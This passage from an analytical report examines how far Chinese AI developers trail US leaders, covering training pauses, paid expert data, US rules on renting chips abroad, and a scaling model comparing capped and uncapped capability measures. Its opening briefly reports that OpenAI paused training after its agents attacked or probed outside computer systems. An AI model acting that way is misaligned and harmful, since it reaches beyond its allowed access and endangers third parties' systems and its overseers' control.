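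Pauses in training at closed labs narrow the gap instead. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 after its agents attacked or probed outside computer systems. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

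A follower that keeps working gains at most one day for each day the leader stops, so a two-week pause shortens a six-month lag by no more than two weeks, and by less if another leader keeps going. The Next Web reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads. A pause in training and a delay in release look the same from outside because customers wait longer for the next model in both cases, but only the pause brings followers closer to the leader's actual capabilities.

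### Expert data, practice tasks and feedback

Leading developers increasingly pay professionals to write training material. *Everyone's Watching the Wrong Benchmark*, from the investment firm Gradient, gives the example of a former Goldman Sachs analyst who earns $200 an hour to write out how she would reason through a financial model. One company that recruits such experts pays them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Gradient puts the laboratories' total spending on new training data at $10–15 billion a year and says at least one person in the business expects more than $100 billion within two years.

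Gradient describes about a dozen main buyers, so they would spend an average of roughly $1 billion each. MiniMax spent $297 million on all its research and development in the first half of 2026. A million hours of expert work at $200 an hour would cost $200 million, nearly as much as Zhipu spent on all its research compute in the year to June 2025. A follower of that size could not buy data on the same scale, and it could not learn from a technical report what experts such as surgeons had written for a rival.

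Gradient wants to invest in companies that help businesses keep control of their data, so it gains if people believe that private data decides who wins. It also thinks the market is three to five times larger than the reported figures suggest, but does not show how it got that number. Part of its evidence is a Stanford report that frontier models match or beat experts at doctoral-level science but still fail at financial analysis. This suggests a shortage of good training material in finance. But the closed models fail too, so the purchased material had not yet given its buyers a decisive lead in the kind of work it was meant to teach.

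Expert data may also be less exclusive than it looks. A laboratory can own an analyst's written answers but not her knowledge, so another laboratory can hire her or someone with similar training. Gradient itself notes that banks won't sell their data, so laboratories hire the banks' former employees. Followers can do the same, and Chinese companies may pay less for experts, as they do for researchers. A model's answers to customers also reveal some of what it learned from experts, though leaders' defences against distillation make those answers harder to collect in bulk.

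Reinforcement-learning environments are another private asset. An environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of a company's software with a set of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed them. A developer can reuse it for each new model. Other developers can run their own environments on the software that Moonshot released, but they still have to write the tasks. Models can help write them, as one did for DeepSeek's programming problems. Environments should get cheaper to build as models improve, but programs still can't easily judge work such as legal advice, so paid experts are most useful there.

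Customers also supply useful data when they correct a model or give it unusual problems. Open-weight developers get less of this data, and fewer sales, because many people run their models on other companies' machines. Moonshot still gets some from customers who pay it to run Kimi K3. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much such feedback improves the next model.

Gradient expects data to separate companies more than compute does, since anyone can rent compute. But in November 2026 the United States made renting compute much harder for Chinese companies.

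### The limits on rented chips

The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, had seemed to allow such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that export rules did not cover computing capacity sold as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

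On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between them. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

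The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which deliver about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 30% of their capacity. At that rate, pre-training Kimi K2 would take about five months and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 17. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models without its supplier needing a licence, but not enough to train a flagship model at a competitive speed.

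A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, described the first effects. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters had described the chip rule, in force for only about a week, as a threat of further delay. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and claimed that a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion.

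Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot had also reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which is more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year.

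The rule may be weaker than it looks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and that BIS will decide case by case. Lawyers also think the rule could be challenged. BIS claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

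Chinese companies are also looking for other chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers do, and that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 has twice the memory and about five times the memory bandwidth of Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to other chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

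### The nine-month forecast

Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, starting from Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models. The article says the chip rule and the defences against distillation could widen the lag, but gives no calculation or source for the extra three months. It also notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests.

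An average lag of nine months is still plausible for a single company. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. If each new flagship is equally far behind on release, a flagship every six months gives an average lag of about six months, because the lag grows until the next release. With one flagship a year, the average would be about nine months. The lag for open-weight models as a group would grow less, since Moonshot also releases smaller updates and other developers would release models between its flagships.

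Leaders would have to improve twice as fast as followers for the whole group to go from six months behind to nine within a year, but only 1.2 times as fast for the same change over two years. A modest but lasting advantage could therefore widen the gap as much as a severe shock in 2027.

### Scores with a ceiling and measures without one

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect the gap to close in the long run, at least on some measures. It compares a leader that triples its spending on training compute every year with a developer whose budget stays flat. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which the paper puts at 1.36× a year, and from better methods and data, at 2.8× a year. The flat-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year, and the leader's about 11.4-fold.

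On an exam with a maximum of 100%, the two must converge. The leader gets close to the maximum first and has almost nothing left to gain, while the other developer keeps improving and approaches the same maximum later. The same is true of the loss. If the reducible part of the loss is AC^(−α), where C is effective compute and A and α are constants, the difference between them is:

A(C_flat)^(−α) − A(C_leader)^(−α)

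Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them does too in the long run, but it has to grow first because the two developers start level. Fogelson and colleagues cite a scaling law in which halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, which makes α about 0.15. With their growth rates, the difference would peak after about three and a half years and fall to half its peak by about the tenth year.

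Task length has no upper limit, and the leader's advantage on that measure keeps growing. If a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step can therefore manage about 69 steps, while one with 99.5% accuracy can manage about 138, so a small difference in accuracy doubles the length of the tasks a model can do.

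Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizons. They assume that both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The table uses their constants.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Time horizon with a flat budget | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Success on four-hour tasks with a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
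| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 248 hours | 100% | 97% |

The last row implies a task that would take one person about 75 years, so the table should not be read as a prediction, and the paper describes its own version as stylised. The table does show how the same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. The gap in success on four-hour tasks rises to 47 points in the fifth year and falls to 3 by the twelfth. Over the same period, the leader's horizon grows from three times the other model's to about 600 times.

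The time lag also keeps growing, even on the exam. At these growth rates, the developer with the flat budget follows the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed. After ten years it is four and a half years behind, although both may score nearly 100%.

The measure that matters depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours and another who wants it to work alone for as long as possible. The first will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one, but the second will always want the best. Most chess players are already in the first engineer's position, because a program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion and few players need a stronger one. But where customers choose only the top performer, as in a contest for a single contract, the leader can keep winning with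 a tiny advantage.

Whether a measure of ability has a ceiling also affects what access restrictions and chip controls can achieve. If a model becomes dangerous once it can, for example, reliably reproduce a software vulnerability, developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level, and limiting access to the first such model only delays this. Export controls likewise delay a rival on measures with a ceiling, but can keep it behind permanently on measures without one.

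Real followers increase their budgets. MiniMax's research spending, for example, grew 2.4-fold in a year. If its compute grew that fast and it got the same benefits from hardware and methods, it would advance at about 91% of the leader's speed, compared with 55% on a flat budget.

The model also assumes that every developer gets the same improvements in methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep some to themselves, and argue that measures with a ceiling still converge as long as some shared progress continues. But secrecy could make convergence take much longer. On their figures, the leader reaches a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks about three years after GPT-4, and a developer with a flat budget reaches it after 5.7 years. If secrecy meant that better methods gave this developer a yearly gain of 1.7× instead of 2.8×, it would need 9.1 years.
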